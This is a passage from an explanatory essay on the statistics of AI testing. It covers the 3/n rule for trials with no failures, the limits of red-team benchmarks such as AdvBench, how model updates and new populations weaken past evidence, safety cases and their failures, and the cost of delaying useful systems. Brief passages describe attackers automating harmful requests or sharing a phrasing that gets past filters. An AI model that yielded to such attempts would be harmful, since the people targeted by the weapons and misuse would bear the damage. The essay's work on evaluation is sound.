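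Comparing the model with caseworkers matters because stopping the model did not end the bias. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. If an AI system has to be tested before it is used to judge people, it seems fair to test the process it would replace as well.

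Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really determine discrimination after it has happened. This supports running pilots, but it also means that somebody has to suffer the discrimination first. Amsterdam reduced that risk by first running the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Such a test can expose bad predictions, but it can't show how staff will behave once they see the model's advice.

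### How many clean cases it takes

Trials of this size can reveal common failures but not very rare ones. If a system fails each case independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 cases without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and it is lower still for any higher failure rate. So after 300 cases without a failure, an observer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

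In general, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when someone reports that an operation has had no complications. The last column below is for a hospital that uses a system on 1,000 patients a week.

| To show that failures are rarer than | Clean cases needed | Time needed |
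| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 6 years |

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test language models. Seven of the eight are large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1 percent, but none can show that it is below 0.1 percent, since the largest has only 2,100 requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 59 percent chance of a clean score on AdvBench, which has 520 requests. The paper suggests that laboratories report the upper limit on the failure rate alongside a clean score, which would require no extra testing. For AdvBench,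 that limit is 0.57 percent.

The 3/n limit is an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic, especially when someone combines several risks, because each is then assumed to be near its worst plausible value. A hospital choosing between two treatments should not compare a 3/n limit for one with an average for the other.

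When failures do occur, measuring their rate precisely takes many more cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the formula n ≥ (z/d)² × p, where p is the observed failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To measure a rate of about 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, a tester needs about 38,000 cases.

### When past cases are a poor guide

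A developer can send 300,000 requests to a language model fairly cheaply. It is often harder to meet the rule's assumptions that the test cases are independent random draws from the same conditions as future use, and that the system stays the same. If a tester writes 3,000 requests by rewording 30, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 cases would.

Software changes faster than trials finish. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI system, which scored examinations from 1 to 10 and sent those with a 10 to two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared this version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45 percent of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but the randomised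 evidence is about version 1.7. An update to a language model could introduce a failure that the old version never had, so the count of cases without a failure would have to start again.

New populations cause similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, and the system found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones.

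A clean overall record can also hide the risk to a group that hardly appears in it. If 30 of 300 clean cases involved people who speak little English, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 percent overall but 10 percent for that group. *The Evidence Ladder* therefore asks whom the evidence came from, because pilots tend to begin in well-funded hospitals and universities before the systems spread to places with fewer staff and worse networks.

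The assumptions don't hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker who automates 100,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting that help at least once. If one phrasing works reliably, the attacker can share it, and the model will fail nearly every time someone uses it.

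Monitoring after release can catch some of these changes. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends that organisations record predictions, outcomes, complaints and every time a person overrides the system, and that they decide in advance what would make them withdraw it. But when people act on predictions, they also change the outcomes. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and Wong and colleagues counted those orders as part of the evidence that a patient had sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it was. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. A correct alert can also look false if prompt treatment prevents the illness.

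### Safety cases

No one can run a randomised trial to test whether releasing a model helps terrorists build a weapon, and waiting for monitoring to show it would be reckless. Industries where disasters are rare have long used safety cases instead, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. After a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator.

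The argument starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For example, a developer might claim that its new model will not give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacks the necessary skill | Experts tried hard to bring it out and failed | Someone else uses a better method |
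| Filters would block the requests anyway | Hired attackers rarely got past them | Real attackers have more time |
| Thieves cannot take the model and run it without filters | An outside team tested the security | An employee helps the thieves |

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument a developer of advanced AI could make that its model is safe. It could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last two are much harder to support with today's methods.

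This format lets a critic challenge a particular step and shows which steps depend on each other. Suppose the developer's main claim holds if either the model lacks the skill or the filters work, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. But if the same team tested both and overlooked the same trick, that chance could be close to 10 percent. These probabilities are usually judgements, not measurements, so a safety case can't give the kind of assurance that 300,000 clean cases would.

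The main objection to safety cases is that people can write them to justify decisions they have already made. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the dangers that caused the fire. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

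An AI developer with a release date and impatient customers faces the same temptation. If it would have produced a convincing document whether or not the model was safe, the document is no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is 1). To make the document stronger evidence, the developer could state before testing which results would defeat its argument, and pay a separate team to write the case against release. A regulator with the power to refuse release would help most, since the developer would then have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the launch. Even then, the regulator would need enough expertise to notice what the argument leaves out.

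### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding proof can also do harm by keeping a useful system from people who need it. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The first safety results came out in 2023, and the full results about two and a half years later. A programme screening a million women a year that waited for the full results before using AI would have found about 3,500 fewer cancers at screening in that time. Doctors would have found many of the missed cancers later, some at a more advanced stage.

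*The Evidence Ladder* gives three replies to the charge that it would stifle innovation: medicines and aircraft already go through staged testing, low-stakes systems would need little evidence, and systems rushed into use cause scandals that turn the public against AI. The first two replies are reasonable. The third is doubtful, because more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the critical study. If bad publicity doesn't reliably remove weak systems, buyers and regulators have more reason to ask for evidence at the start.

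Weak systems also do harm. In the Michigan data, Epic's first model raised alerts for more than 6,000 patients who did not have sepsis, and each alert took attention from other patients. Testing can be cheap by comparison. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about 535,000 euros on Smart Check, including consultants. That is less than three months of the 2.4 million euros a year it had hoped to save, though the savings never came. Small developers would find such sums harder to afford, so Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want public money for shared test data and computing.

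A system can be used and tested at the same time. Half of the women in the Swedish trial had AI-supported screening while the researchers were still finding out whether it worked. A health service can rarely install a system in all its hospitals at once. If it draws lots to decide the order, it can compare the hospitals that have started with those still waiting, and the trial causes hardly any delay.

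Updates are harder to fit into this, since no developer of language models will leave its product unchanged for five years. A hospital could keep using the version it has tested while the new one runs silently on the same patients. It would switch once the new version had done at least as well, including for the groups the old version served worst. The developer would have to keep the old version available for a few months longer.
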